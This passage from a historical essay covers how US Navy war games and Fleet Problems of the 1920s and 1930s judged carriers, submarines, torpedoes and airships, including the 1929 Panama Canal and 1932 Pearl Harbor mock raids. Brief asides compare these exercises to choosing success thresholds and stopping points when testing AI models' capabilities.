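Suppose each side has three carriers, and the planes from one carrier can always disable one enemy carrier. If both sides strike at the same moment, all six carriers are disabled. If one side finds the other first and strikes before the enemy launches its planes, it disables all three enemy carriers and loses none of its own.

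Having more carriers may not help the side that is found first. If a side with three carriers finds a side with four and strikes first, it disables three of them. The fourth strikes back and disables one, but the remaining two then disable it, so the smaller side wins with two carriers left. Under the square law, the larger side would have won with two or three left.

The example assumes that every strike succeeds, which overstates the advantage of striking first in a real battle. If each strike had an even chance of success, the first three would disable all three enemy carriers only one time in eight, so the enemy would usually have at least one left to strike back with. The example also leaves out defending fighters and any enemy planes already in the air. Even so, being found first is much more dangerous for a carrier fleet than for a line of battleships.

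A game in the 1924–25 course produced a messier version of the same result. Two large American carriers met six small British ones, with roughly the same number of planes on each side. The Americans wrecked four flight decks and lost two, which left them with none and the British with two. The College noted that a large flight deck was as easy to wreck as a small one, so the number of decks in a fleet mattered as well as the number of planes.

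By 1932 Laning, now president of the College, had concluded that a fleet had to hit the enemy's carriers as early as possible to win control of the air, because shooting down planes would not be enough. That made scouting far more urgent, and it made high speed valuable to a carrier, which might have to operate far from the battleships' protection.

### Running out of planes and flight decks

The games showed how quickly a fleet could use up its air force over a whole campaign. Under the 1923 rules, a plane had a 4 percent chance on each flight of not getting back to its carrier and a 5 percent chance of being wrecked on landing. After ten flights, a carrier that started with 72 planes could expect to have about 29 left, even if the enemy never fired a shot.

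That result depends heavily on the rules. With the 1 percent landing risk of 1933 and the other figure unchanged, about 43 planes would survive. But either number is alarming for a fleet thousands of miles from its factories, and combat would add to the losses. In 1931 the Bureau of Aeronautics warned that for the first nine months of a war the whole American aircraft industry would do no more than replace losses. Before the war, the Navy prepared to train pilots in large numbers. Japan did not, and it could not replace the experienced carrier pilots it lost.

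Damaged flight decks were a similar problem. The early rules assumed that only a shipyard could repair one, so a carrier hit by a few small bombs was lost for the rest of the campaign. In 1926 Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, who was studying carrier operations at the College with model decks and cardboard airplanes, pointed out that carriers needed decks that could be repaired quickly. The next American carrier, *Ranger*, had a light wooden flight deck above an open hangar.

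*Ranger* had a wooden deck partly because of the games and partly because her designers wanted to save weight high up in the ship. The Navy kept the wooden deck on the larger *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* and added arresting gear at both ends, so that planes could still land if a bomb wrecked one end. During the war *Enterprise*'s crew repeatedly patched her deck, and she fought in nearly every carrier battle in the Pacific. The Japanese carrier *Shōkaku*, damaged in the Coral Sea in May 1942, was still out of action when the Battle of Midway began a month later.

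### The 1933 game and the run to Manila

Until the mid-1930s, War Plan Orange generally had the fleet sail straight from Hawaii to the Philippines while the Army held out there. Officers called this run the "through ticket to Manila", and students tested it again in Operations IV, the big game of 1933.

As usual, Orange attacked the Blue fleet on its way west. Blue reached the southern Philippines with more strength than Orange had left, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships. In earlier games that might have counted as a victory. Van Auken asked what would happen to the ships next.

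The battleships would stay afloat only as long as their pumps kept running. The southern harbors had no repair yards. Manila had one floating dry dock, but it was built for the battleships of 1907, and those in service by 1933 were about twice as large. In this game the Japanese had also captured Manila before the fleet could get there. The damaged Japanese battleships could go home to fully equipped yards and come back. Neither side could build new battleships in time to matter, so Japan would end up with the stronger fleet in the western Pacific.

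None of these facts was new. The Navy knew the size of its dry dock, and Army students had been telling their naval classmates that the Philippines could not hold out long enough. The game put them together in the order a commander would meet them. A Fleet Problem could not easily have done this, because it ended soon after the battle and the "torpedoed" battleships then sailed home undamaged.

The conclusion did not depend much on the exact damage rules. With a lead of about ten battleships to six, the Americans could not send four back to Hawaii for repairs without losing their advantage. More generous rules might have saved a ship or two, but the fleet would still have had no dry dock closer than Hawaii.

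The College's president, Luke McNamee, sent van Auken's analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations. Friedman found no other game report in the War Plans Division's files that had been sent to the Chief. By 1935 the Army and Navy had a new joint plan, in which they no longer promised to relieve the Philippines. The fleet would instead advance in steps, capturing islands and building bases where it could repair its ships. From then on, the College's annual big game included capturing an island base.

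In the Hoover Institution's webinar, Friedman said that the Chief of Naval Operations changed the plan in response to the report. His book says, a little more cautiously, that the Navy would probably not have accepted the change without the game. Friedman's notes also mention an earlier warning. In 1930, American radio operators secretly followed Japanese naval maneuvers, which suggested that Japan knew how to defeat the American plan. An official history of naval codebreaking credits the analysis of those maneuvers with a change in the plan. Planners may therefore have had serious doubts about the run to Manila before the students played it. The game gave them another reason to abandon it, because even a fleet that fought its way through would have had nowhere to repair its battleships.

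## What did the carrier raids of 1929 to 1938 show, and who believed them?

The fleet first tried large carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, in a Fleet Problem in January 1929. Over the next nine years American carriers made mock raids on the Panama Canal, Pearl Harbor and the coast of California, and their planes usually got through. Officers disagreed about what this proved, because the carriers often fared badly and nobody knew how much damage real bombs would have done.

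### The raid on the Panama Canal

In Fleet Problem IX, the Black fleet had to close the Panama Canal while the Blue fleet defended it. The scenario included imaginary Blue reinforcements sailing from Virginia, so Black had to act before they could pass through to the Pacific. Black had the carrier *Saratoga*, while Blue had the carrier *Lexington*, 145 naval aircraft and, by MacDonald's count, the help of 37 Army planes based near the canal.

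Black's commander, Admiral William Pratt, started from Magdalena Bay in Mexico, 2,750 nautical miles from Panama. He planned to steam south toward the Galápagos Islands with his battleships, destroyers and *Saratoga*, then turn and approach the canal from an unexpected direction. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the budget did not cover enough fuel to take all the destroyers that way. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who had filled *Langley*'s deck with planes and now commanded the battle fleet's aircraft, suggested sending *Saratoga* with only the light cruiser *Omaha* and making the last part of the run at high speed. Pratt agreed, so the Navy's first trial of an independent carrier force came about partly because of a fuel shortage. An admiral aboard *Omaha* outranked Reeves but let him command because the group's main job was an air attack.

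Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor, who commanded Blue, guessed correctly what Pratt would try. He spread out his cruisers and most of his destroyers to find Black at least two days before it could launch planes, and kept *Lexington* near his battleships for protection. On January 25, a false report of the Black battleships' position led *Lexington* to launch a strike. The battleships were only 15 miles away, behind a heavy squall, and they came out of the rain and opened fire on her. The umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her damaged instead of sunk and limited her to 18 knots.

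This encounter helped Reeves. A Blue destroyer reported *Saratoga*'s position before *Saratoga* "sank" it, and *Detroit*, the cruiser that had to change sides, kept Taylor informed. Taylor ordered *Lexington* to go after *Saratoga*, but at 18 knots *Lexington* could not get close. Without the squall, *Saratoga* might have had to fight another carrier before launching any planes at the canal.

At 5:48 a.m. on January 26, *Saratoga* began launching her strike from 140 miles away. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives the number of planes as 70 and *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, a Navy chronology, gives 69, while *Time* reported only 45 just after the exercise. The planes reached the Miraflores and Pedro Miguel locks at about seven and achieved complete surprise. Navy fighters drove off the few Army fighters on patrol. Black lost no planes to enemy action, although several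 ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender". The umpires ruled that the strike had destroyed the locks, so the Blue reinforcements would have to sail around Cape Horn.

That morning, navigational errors led *Saratoga* and *Omaha* to three Blue battleships where they expected to find their own, and the umpires ruled *Saratoga* sunk. A Blue submarine then fired four torpedoes at her from 1,200 yards, which the Naval History and Heritage Command counts as a second sinking. *Lexington*, now free of her speed limit, sent planes that caught *Saratoga* while she was landing her own, which MacDonald counts as a third. But *Saratoga* stayed in the exercise, and the two carriers later fired their 8-inch guns at each other from about nine miles. The next morning, Blue planes from the Canal Zone mistakenly bombed their own carrier, *Lexington*.

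### Was the canal worth a carrier?

Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the United States Fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation. He worried that commanders had often put the carriers, especially *Saratoga*, in great danger. Pratt thought closing the canal justified risking the ship and even losing it.

Pratt's trade was a good one if the bombs would have closed the canal for long enough to matter, but that depended on a ruling, because the exercise used no live bombs on the locks. Wiley's concern rested on firmer evidence. Enemy battleships had come within gun range of a carrier twice in two days, once when *Lexington* was operating with the main fleet and once when *Saratoga* was with a single cruiser. Neither arrangement had kept the carrier out of range, and the Navy had only two such ships.

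The planes' short range made the danger worse. Reeves had to bring *Saratoga* within 140 miles of a defended coast, and the planes took over an hour to reach the locks. The carrier had to stay within range of her planes for well over two hours so that they could return, while Blue forces were searching for her. Even an officer with no prejudice against aircraft could find this alarming.

Other officers were more excited. The raid made a "profound impression on naval tacticians", according to *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, and in the 1930 maneuvers the fleet for the first time included a tactical unit built around a carrier. In November 1930 the U.S. Naval Institute (1930) published an article predicting that ships like *Saratoga* would form the core of a "highly mobile naval air striking force". It mentioned that *Lexington* had once covered 770 nautical miles in a day, an average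 of 32 knots. But even this enthusiast wanted cruisers to accompany the carriers to make up for their lack of gun power.

Politicians used the raid for their own purposes. *Time* reported that it strengthened the case for the Navy's cruiser program, then before Congress, and for a second canal, through Nicaragua. Before the exercise had ended, Senator Edge of New Jersey went on the radio to ask for $150,000 to survey the canal route.

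### Carriers against carriers, and against battleships

Fleet Problem X, held in the Caribbean in March 1930, tested carriers against other ships instead of a fixed target. Blue had *Saratoga* and *Langley*, and Black had *Lexington*. Blue's commander kept his carrier planes on deck for the first two days, largely because of rough weather. Black kept searching, with planes in Haiti flying from dawn to dark and *Lexington* sending out fighters and scouts every three hours for 12 hours on the second day.

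On the fifth day, *Lexington*'s planes found *Saratoga* and damaged her flight deck. A second attack put her out of action before her crew could move her planes to the usable end of the deck and launch them. *Lexington* then sent 15 planes, and later 12 more, against *Langley* and disabled her flight deck too. Blue had lost both its carriers before the main battle began. The result matched what the Newport games had shown about striking first.

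MacDonald's *Last of the Fleet Problems* records much milder rulings on Blue's battleships. *West Virginia* lost two anti-aircraft guns, and *New Mexico* lost four and an observation plane. *California* lost an observation plane, some of its crew and 15 percent of its main guns' fire. All three could still fight. *Time* commented that only the umpire, Rear Admiral Thomas Magruder, could tell how many ships had sunk or which side had won.

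Magruder's rulings were probably fair to the aircraft of 1930. As late as 1934, after Problem XV, the fleet's commander in chief complained about planes that could carry only 100-pound bombs, which had little chance of stopping an armored ship. He wanted at least three-quarters of carrier planes to carry 500- or 1,000-pound bombs.

Problem XII, in 1931, put a fleet with many aircraft and few battleships against a fleet with the opposite mix. *Air Attacks* (1931), in New Zealand's Gisborne Times, carried an assessment of that year's exercise. Aircraft had damaged the attackers' convoy, but even their greatest efforts did not slow the attacking fleet. By the end the defenders had almost run out of planes, bombs and fuel. The carriers had also lacked protection against gunfire and could not escape while launching or landing planes. An officer who read these practical complaints could reasonably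 doubt that aircraft alone would stop a fleet.

### Yarnell's raid on Pearl Harbor

The most famous raid took place on Sunday, February 7, 1932, during Grand Joint Exercise 4. This was an Army and Navy exercise, not a Fleet Problem, in which Blue had to recapture Oahu from a Black garrison. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded Blue's carriers. His account, which he signed less than three weeks after the raid, survives as the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932).

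Yarnell took *Lexington*, *Saratoga* and seven destroyers ahead of the main fleet. During the night of February 6 he found his position by taking bearings on two lighthouses, which defenders in a real war might have switched off. The sky was overcast, the sea was rough and the wind was blowing at 35 knots. At about 5:40 a.m., 40 miles off the northern tip of Oahu, he began launching 150 planes.

Searchlights picked up one squadron as it crossed the coast. The planes attacked hangars and anti-aircraft guns at Wheeler Field, hangars at Luke Field on Ford Island in Pearl Harbor, and depots at Schofield Barracks, the main Army post. They met very little opposition, and every plane returned to its carrier.

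The defenders had made some preparations, though. They had set out dummy aircraft at Luke Field, which several Blue squadrons machine-gunned, and scattered many of their real planes among small outlying fields, where Blue found some of them. They had also emptied the ammunition depot that *Lexington*'s bombers attacked. Blue also had far more aircraft. Shane Reilly, writing for the Army War College's War Room, puts the Black garrison at 45 land-based aircraft, less than a third of Yarnell's strike.

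In that wind the carriers had to slow to between six and ten knots to launch or land planes. Submarine *S-42* approached within 2,500 yards of *Saratoga* and signaled that she had fired two torpedoes, for which an umpire assessed 19 percent damage. On February 10 the umpires ruled that a 2,000-pound bomb had put *Saratoga*'s flight deck permanently out of action. After another air attack the next day, they raised her total damage to 70 percent and halved her speed.

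Blue's air strength fell even faster, by the figures in Yarnell's report:

| Time | All carrier planes available | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, before the first raid | 155 | 76 |
| February 8 | 134 | 63 |
| February 10, before the third raid | About 125 | 56 |
| Night of February 10 | 52 | 3 |
| February 12, after the landing | 23 | 0 |

Umpires first charged Blue with losing 16 fighters in the air battles of February 10. Later that day the Chief Umpire left it with three, and Yarnell gives no reason for the difference. Those three had to protect the troops who landed on February 12. In War Room, Reilly finds that the umpires assessed heavy losses to the attackers but little damage ashore. General Malin Craig, who commanded the landing force, concluded that a landing required control of the air.

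Yarnell disagreed sharply with the rulings. He wrote that an exercise could demonstrate movement, timing and endurance, but that "damage to targets is not demonstrated". He complained that umpires often worked from incomplete information and from rules that "often react in artificial, misleading, or unforeseen ways". He estimated that the first raid would have ruined Ford Island as an air base, and that the three raids together would have given Blue undisputed control of the air.

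Yarnell had planned the raids, so his estimates need checking as well. Bombers dropped 45 bombs at the ammunition depot from 7,000 feet, and he reported 16 hits. But only eight of these landed within 100 feet of the target, and two were between 200 and 300 feet away. That might be close enough to damage a spread-out depot, but a bomb that missed a battleship by 200 feet would have done it little harm. Yarnell's objection to the umpires still stands, because a better estimate of the damage would have required testing bombs on hangars and parked aircraft, and neither he nor the umpires had such results from the exercise.

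Yarnell was more cautious on one point than his later reputation suggests. He thought an enemy would probably base its aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He wrote that it was "hardly likely" that any nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defenses when it had other means. This was sensible in 1932, because the United States itself had only two large carriers, but Japan sent six against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

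He also warned that the fleet's tactical exercises were "apt to be most misleading" because they usually ended after one flight. A single surprise attack needs far fewer carriers than a week of operations. Similarly, testers can count an AI model as successful if it completes a task once in ten attempts, or only if it does so nearly every time. The first standard gives better warning if one success is enough to do serious harm, as it might have been at the canal. The second is a better guide to whether anyone could rely on the model day after day, as Craig's troops had to rely on Yarnell's fighters.

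### How the story grew

Popular accounts have made the 1932 raid more dramatic than it was. We Are The Mighty, a military website, describes Yarnell's planes "destroying" every battleship in the harbor. Yarnell's detailed list of his squadrons' targets included no battleships. In the scenario, the Black fleet had already left Hawaii, and the garrison's naval force consisted of submarines and a small mine squadron.

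American Heritage's *Early Warning* also says Black had battleships, but places them at sea during the attack. It claims that the umpires' final report ignored the raid and concluded that carriers attacking a strongly defended Oahu would risk serious damage and heavy aircraft losses. The article quotes this conclusion without identifying the document, so the charge that the umpires left out the raid remains unproven. Even if the quotation is genuine, it is weak evidence of prejudice, because the umpires had just ruled *Saratoga* 70 percent damaged and Yarnell himself doubted that such an attack would be worth the risk.

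American Heritage adds that Japanese observers sent Tokyo a thorough report on the raid. In 1936 a study at Japan's naval war college recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor. Yarnell may have influenced that advice, but the passage American Heritage quotes does not mention him. Japanese officers also had an example from their own history, since Japan had opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack on a fleet at its base.

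Historians have also confused the dates. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) places the raid in Fleet Problem XIII and credits it to *Lexington* alone. But the catalog entry for the U.S. Naval War College's *Memorandum, Umpire reports* (1932) lists Grand Joint Exercise 4 and Problem XIII as separate exercises. Problem XIII followed in March, between Hawaii and the West Coast. Yarnell again commanded the American side's aircraft and again concluded that the Navy had far too few carriers for a war in the Pacific. According to MacDonald, he also noticed that whenever each side had one carrier, each side's first aim was to destroy the other's.

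### Caution in the late 1930s

By 1937 commanders had years of experience with large carriers but still disagreed about where to put them. In Problem XVIII, Black's commander kept his carriers with the main body of the fleet. His air commander objected that a carrier tied to slow battleships was certain to be lost. He argued that once an enemy carrier came within range, "no security remains until it, its squadrons, or both, are destroyed". Black's commander defended his decision and suggested using the small carrier *Ranger* to scout and to observe where the battleships' shells fell.

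Problem XIX, in 1938, gave both men evidence to cite. In its first phase, patrol bombers from San Diego put *Lexington* out of the exercise. In the second, *Saratoga* launched another mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Its planes bombed the naval air base, the Army's Hickam and Wheeler Fields and a radio station, and returned to the ship. MacDonald puts the launch some 1,000 miles from Oahu. That must be an error, because the round trip would have been more than twice the range of the Wildcat, a fighter that entered service later. He may have meant 100 miles. In the last phase, planes from both carriers attacked the naval bases at Mare Island and Alameda, near San Francisco, without opposition.

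The Navy therefore had two successful mock raids on Pearl Harbor to learn from before 1941. A former dive-bomber pilot, writing on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, calls it "mystifying" that the country was still so unprepared. Part of the explanation may be that the defenders in 1932 knew an attack was coming, as a peacetime garrison would not, and had moved their ammunition and dispersed their planes.

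Jones argues that the official reports on the 1929 and 1932 raids focused on operational problems and neglected the raids' strategic meaning, because officers interpreted them through "battleship-centric thinking". He does not think these officers were foolish, since they had little money, conflicting advice and no recent war to guide them, and many of the risks they worried about were real. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King, who had led the Bureau of Aeronautics and had good reason to promote carriers, warned against using them for sustained strikes and stressed their limitations while launching and recovering planes. *Saratoga*'s experiences in 1929 and 1932 supported his view.

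Friedman holds that carriers could not yet reliably sink battleships at sea in 1939, which also supports the cautious officers. Carrier planes had reached a canal, airfields and other carriers, which light bombs could put out of action, but an armored ship that could steer and shoot back was a harder target. An officer who took the canal raid as proof that the battleship was obsolete would have gone well beyond the evidence.

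Jones's criticism fits the dispute of 1937 better. Battleships were hard to sink, but that did not mean carriers belonged beside them. In Problem IX, *Lexington* had stayed near her own battleships and still come under the enemy's guns. In Problem X, one carrier had disabled two others before the battleships met, and in Problem XIII Yarnell had seen both sides search for carriers first. The Black commander could reasonably doubt that his planes would sink the enemy's battleships, but he had much less reason to keep his carriers at the pace of his own battleships.

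## Which capabilities did the exercises miss or misjudge?

Officers argued about carriers for years, but few foresaw how much damage American submarines would do to Japan, and neither the Newport games nor the Fleet Problems predicted it. Hoffman notes in *The American Wolf Packs* that submariners made up only 2 percent of the Navy's manpower during the war, yet their boats accounted for 55 percent of Japan's shipping losses.

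The exercises also gave little warning of how badly the submarine campaign would start. According to the National Park Service's *War in the Pacific*, American submarines sank 180 ships in 1942, totaling 725,000 tons. Germany, which had more submarines, sank 1,160 ships totaling over 6 million tons. The Americans had good boats, but their crews had trained to hide and their torpedoes often failed.

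### Why submarine crews learned to hide

Hoffman finds that the large number of aircraft in the Fleet Problems convinced the fleet that submarines were easy to find from the air. Commanders came to care most about staying unseen. Before the war, the commander of the Asiatic squadron threatened to remove any submarine captain whose periscope was sighted in an exercise. Submariners also considered it suicidal to operate within 500 miles of an enemy air base, according to the National Park Service.

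Aircraft were a real danger to submerged submarines. Rear Admiral Thomas Withers took command of the Pacific submarines in January 1941, and the U.S. Naval Institute published his account of the following months in 1950. He wrote that in good conditions an observer in an aircraft could see a submarine 125 feet down. Some of his officers thought this was a freak result, so he had airmen drop firecracker-sized bombs on the submarines they spotted. Several crews surfaced to find the bombs on their decks.

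In peacetime, submarines seldom dived below 100 feet, although they were designed for 250 to 300. Most went to their design depth only once every two or three years, after an overhaul. Crews also neglected to practice evasion. The exercises therefore showed how easily aircraft could spot a shallow submarine, but very little about whether it could escape.

Many submarines survived being found during the war. Early in 1942 a Japanese destroyer almost caught the submarine *Plunger* on the surface near Tokyo Bay. Eight depth charges exploded around her as she dived, but the charges from the next three attacks went off well above her once she was deep. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Japan counted 468 American submarines sunk, but enemy action directly destroyed at most 41. Submarine duty was still very dangerous, since 41 was nearly a sixth of the boats that went on patrol.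 The exercises correctly showed that aircraft could find submarines, but wrongly treated a submarine that had been found as almost certain to be sunk.

The belief that submarines were easy to find may also have made the fleet less likely to practice hunting enemy ones. StrategyPage lists convoy operations and anti-submarine warfare as gaps in the Navy's otherwise excellent training. In the first half of 1942, German submarines sank hundreds of ships in American waters.

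### What caution cost in 1942

Commanders feared aircraft, so they recommended the "sound attack". The submarine captain stayed too deep to use his periscope and aimed by listening to the target's propellers, which gave him a direction but no dependable range.

Gruner's *U.S. Pacific Submarines in World War II* reports that only 31 of the 4,873 attacks analyzed after the war were aimed by sound, and that none of the 31 succeeded. Alden, a submarine veteran who helped check American claims against Japanese records, estimates that 43 percent of all torpedo attacks hit their targets. At that rate, the chance of 31 failures in a row would be 0.57³¹, or less than one in 30 million. Captains may have fired by sound mainly when their chances were already poor, but the method still looks close to useless.

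These numbers also weaken the popular explanation that American submarines failed in 1942 because they relied mainly on sound attacks. The historian Ransom calls that reliance a myth. Sound attacks made up less than 7 percent of the Asiatic Fleet's submarine attacks between December 1941 and March 1942. Captains apparently distrusted the method and went back to their periscopes.

Staying submerged all day probably did more harm. By Gruner's figures, a modern submarine cruised at about 15 knots on the surface but only about 2.5 knots underwater, where it had to save its battery. In 12 hours it could cover 180 nautical miles on the surface or 30 submerged. A captain who stayed deep also saw far less. Ransom finds that submarines in the Philippines were slow to reach their patrol areas and respond to reports of Japanese ships.

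Senior officers made matters worse by urging caution on the first day of the war. One told his captains, "Your crews are more valuable than anything else. Bring them back." When the main Japanese invasion force reached Lingayen Gulf two weeks later, only the old *S-38* got in and sank one ship.

The Navy replaced many submarine captains in 1942. Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), an influential history of the campaign, says it relieved about 40 of 135, mostly for lack of results. In *The First Skipper Problem*, Junge checked the patrol records and could confirm only 29 of 131. Of those 29, 14 lost their commands over poor patrols and ten over their physical or mental health. Five of the 14 later commanded submarines again.

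Junge thinks most of the unproductive captains were probably acting as the Navy had trained them to. In the first year of the war, 76 of almost 200 patrols ended without an attack. Some of those captains found no targets, but the number is too large to blame on a few timid men.

### The missing war on merchant shipping

Before the war, the Navy planned to use its submarines to scout for the battle fleet and ambush enemy warships. War Plan Orange ended with a blockade of Japan, but planners expected to win a fleet battle first. Hoffman writes that the Navy never gamed an attack on Japanese shipping, but Friedman found some small-scale submarine attacks on trade in the Newport games, though no large campaign.

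He suggests that the political setting of the games explains the gap. Players assumed that Britain and other powers with colonies in Asia would stay neutral, and a submarine campaign that sank neutral ships might have brought them into the war against the United States. The law was also an obstacle, since treaties of 1930 and 1936 normally required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. StrategyPage notes that the Navy had written such limits into its regulations.

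Even without these obstacles, a Fleet Problem would have been a poor test of attacks on trade, because they work slowly. Gruner calculates that American submarines sank an average of 0.8 merchant ships per patrol. An umpire who followed one crew would have seen them spend weeks at sea and perhaps sink nothing. But over 1,474 Pacific patrols, the submarines sank nearly 1,200 merchant ships. Japan's cargo fleet shrank from 6 million tons at the start of the war to about 5 million by the end of 1943, and to less than 3 million a year later.

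Some officers did see the possibility of unrestricted submarine warfare. In the spring of 1939, strategists at Newport proposed declaring "war zones" around the fleet. Hoffman writes that they presented the zones as defensive but intended to use them to attack Japanese shipping without restriction. Senior leaders accepted the need for such a campaign well before Pearl Harbor, yet submarine crews kept training for their old mission. On December 7, 1941, the Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

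The exercises had missed the best use of the submarine, but they helped produce boats that suited the new mission well. A 2020 article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that Fleet Problems in the 1920s had shown that submarines were too slow to keep up with the battle fleet. The Navy therefore decided that they should operate alone, and in 1931 submarine officers asked for boats that could carry at least two months' supplies.

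### A torpedo with almost no live tests

Warships of the 1920s had armor belts and bulges along their sides to absorb a torpedo's explosion. In 1922 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance secretly ordered its torpedo station at Newport to find a way around this protection. Engineers there developed a magnetic exploder, which was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and set off the torpedo a few feet beneath the ship. According to a 2021 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an explosion beneath a ship could break its keel, so one torpedo might be enough to sink it.

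On May 26, 1926, the station fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an old submarine, *L-8*. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, one passed under her without exploding and the other sank her. The Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* calls this the only destructive test in 19 years of development before the war.

One success in two attempts gives almost no information about reliability. An exploder that worked only 10 percent of the time would have a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), and one that worked 90 percent of the time would have the same chance of failing at least once. Holwitt writes in *Execute Against Japan* that the Bureau nevertheless told submariners they would need only one shot per target.

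The Fleet Problems could not correct this mistake because crews fired practice torpedoes without explosives, and umpires assumed that a well-aimed one would have gone off. Hoffman writes that a generation of submariners never heard a live torpedo explode. Someone testing an AI model's hacking ability may also stop the model before the last, harmful step. That is sensible, but the tester then needs another way to check whether that step would have worked.

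The torpedo had three serious faults, and each made the others harder to find. It ran 10 to 11 feet deeper than its setting. The magnetic exploder might then fail to react, or set off the torpedo before it reached the target. A backup device was supposed to explode the torpedo if it struck the hull, but the device's firing pin often failed. A captain who saw no damage could not tell which fault was to blame, or whether he had missed.

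Captain John Wilkes, who led the Asiatic Fleet's submarines, reported the problem in January 1942, but the Bureau dismissed his concerns. By February the Bureau had run its own tests and found a depth error of only four feet, according to HistoryNet. Submariners then made their own measurements, and by August they were setting torpedoes to run shallower. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to switch off the magnetic exploder.

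The remaining fault was in the contact pin. On July 24, 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker with two torpedoes fired from a sharp angle. Her captain then moved to within 1,000 yards and fired eight more straight at the tanker's side. All eight hit, and none exploded. To find out why, submariners at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes at a cliff and dropped dummy warheads from a crane. They found that the pin tended to jam in a square hit, the textbook shot, but could work in a glancing one.

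### Night fighting

The Navy also left submarine crews poorly prepared to fight at night. Hoffman writes that it considered night training unsafe and overlooked it, even though German submarines were already attacking successfully on the surface at night. American submariners had tried attacking in groups before the war but stopped because they feared hitting one another and could not communicate well enough. Radar and better radios later reduced that danger, and the first American group patrol sailed in October 1943.

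Surface ships faced a similar danger in night battles, where many darkened ships steering close together at high speed could collide. In August 1927, two Japanese cruisers hit two destroyers during a night exercise, sinking one and killing about 120 men. Japan kept training hard at night because it hoped to weaken the larger American fleet before the main battle. American destroyers also practiced night torpedo attacks, but within tighter safety limits.

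On the night of August 8–9, 1942, seven Japanese cruisers and a destroyer surprised an Allied force near Savo Island, off Guadalcanal. In less than an hour, they sank or fatally damaged three American heavy cruisers and one Australian one. More than 1,000 Allied sailors died, and no Japanese ship sank in the battle. As the Japanese ships headed home, the American submarine *S-44*, an old boat with an older type of torpedo, sank the cruiser *Kako*.

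The effect of peacetime training is hard to judge from Savo, because Allied crews were exhausted after two days of air attacks, sighting reports had arrived late, and the commanders had divided their cruisers into separate groups. The Battle of Tassafaronga, that November, is better evidence because the Americans had radar, detected eight Japanese destroyers and opened fire first. They sank one destroyer, but Japanese torpedoes sank one American heavy cruiser and badly damaged three more.

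Students at Newport had already imagined Japanese night torpedo attacks, but the Navy badly underestimated the torpedo itself. Japan's Type 93, which ran on pure oxygen, could travel more than 20,000 yards at high speed, several times as far as the American destroyers' torpedo at a similar speed. American commanders often thought they were out of range when they were not. Night practice could have made their crews quicker and steadier, but it would not have revealed a secret Japanese weapon.

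### Weapons that looked better than they were

The exercises also overrated some capabilities. One was the flight-deck cruiser, which did well in the Newport games. It was to have 6-inch guns forward, a short flight deck aft, and about two dozen planes. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let the United States put flight decks on a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, so the design would get more aircraft to sea without using up the country's limited carrier tonnage. It also suited the College's finding that a fleet was safer with many flight decks than with few.

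Players could move such a ship around the game floor without solving the problems of building her. Her flight deck had to be short to leave room for the guns, while aircraft kept getting heavier and needing more space. She would also have carried aircraft fuel and bombs into gun battles. The Navy never built one, so nobody can show that she would have failed. But experience with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which also combined heavy guns with aircraft, is discouraging. The Navy removed their heavy guns in early 1942.

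Rigid airships, which held their gas inside a metal frame, seemed able to search the Pacific faster than any cruiser. *Akron* and *Macon*, both 785 feet long, could launch and recover small scout planes in flight. In exercises they sometimes found the enemy fleet, but umpires repeatedly ruled *Macon* shot down. Airship supporters objected that commanders sent it too close to enemy ships instead of keeping it out of sight and using its planes to search.

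They had a point about tactics, but it did not address the danger from weather. Storms destroyed *Shenandoah* in 1925 and *Akron* in 1933, and *Macon* broke up in rough air in 1935. These were three of the four rigid airships the Navy operated, and 89 people died in the accidents. The exercises had shown the Navy that airships were vulnerable in battle, but an exercise of a few days was much less likely to show how often bad weather would wreck one.

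After the Hawaiian exercise of 1925, Army pilots were confident that land-based bombers could find and sink an enemy fleet. Much of the Army's later hope rested on high-altitude bombing, because anti-aircraft guns were less dangerous there. But as the tests on *Iowa* and *Agamemnon* had suggested, a moving ship could be well clear by the time a bomb landed, and the longer fall from high altitude gave its captain more time to turn.

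At Midway in 1942, Army B-17s attacked the Japanese fleet from high altitude and hit nothing, although their crews reported several hits. Gruner records that three days later another group of B-17s bombed the American submarine *Grayling* by mistake. The submarine dived unharmed, but the crews reported sinking an enemy cruiser. Mistaken reports like these could easily keep airmen confident in their bombing.

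Flying boats, which landed on the water, were a less clear case. Friedman credits the Newport games with showing how hard it would be to search the Pacific, which encouraged the Navy to buy large numbers of these long-range aircraft. Their supporters also wanted to use them as bombers, but disagreed with umpires over how many would survive attacking a defended fleet. When flying boats put *Lexington* out of the 1938 exercise, it looked as if the supporters might be right.

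Wartime experience mostly supported the skeptics. In December 1941, six Catalina flying boats attacked Japanese ships at Jolo, in the Philippines, and the Japanese shot down four. But Catalinas were excellent scouts and later did well against ships at night, including at Midway, where one torpedoed a Japanese tanker. The 1938 exercise correctly showed that flying boats could find and reach a carrier, but it could not show how many would return from a daylight attack.

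### What could the Navy have noticed?

The errors had four main causes. Officers replaced part of a test with an assumption, forbade something for safety, left out a whole mission, or never tested a weapon from launch to explosion. Some could have come to light before the war at little cost:

| Capability | Main cause of the error | Could anyone have noticed before the war? |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines escaping after discovery | Safety: crews rarely dived deep | Yes, by practicing deep dives and evasion |
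| Submarine war on trade | Mission left out | Yes. Germany had shown its power in 1917, and Newport strategists proposed it in 1939 |
| American torpedoes | Never properly tested from launch to explosion | Yes, with a modest series of live shots |
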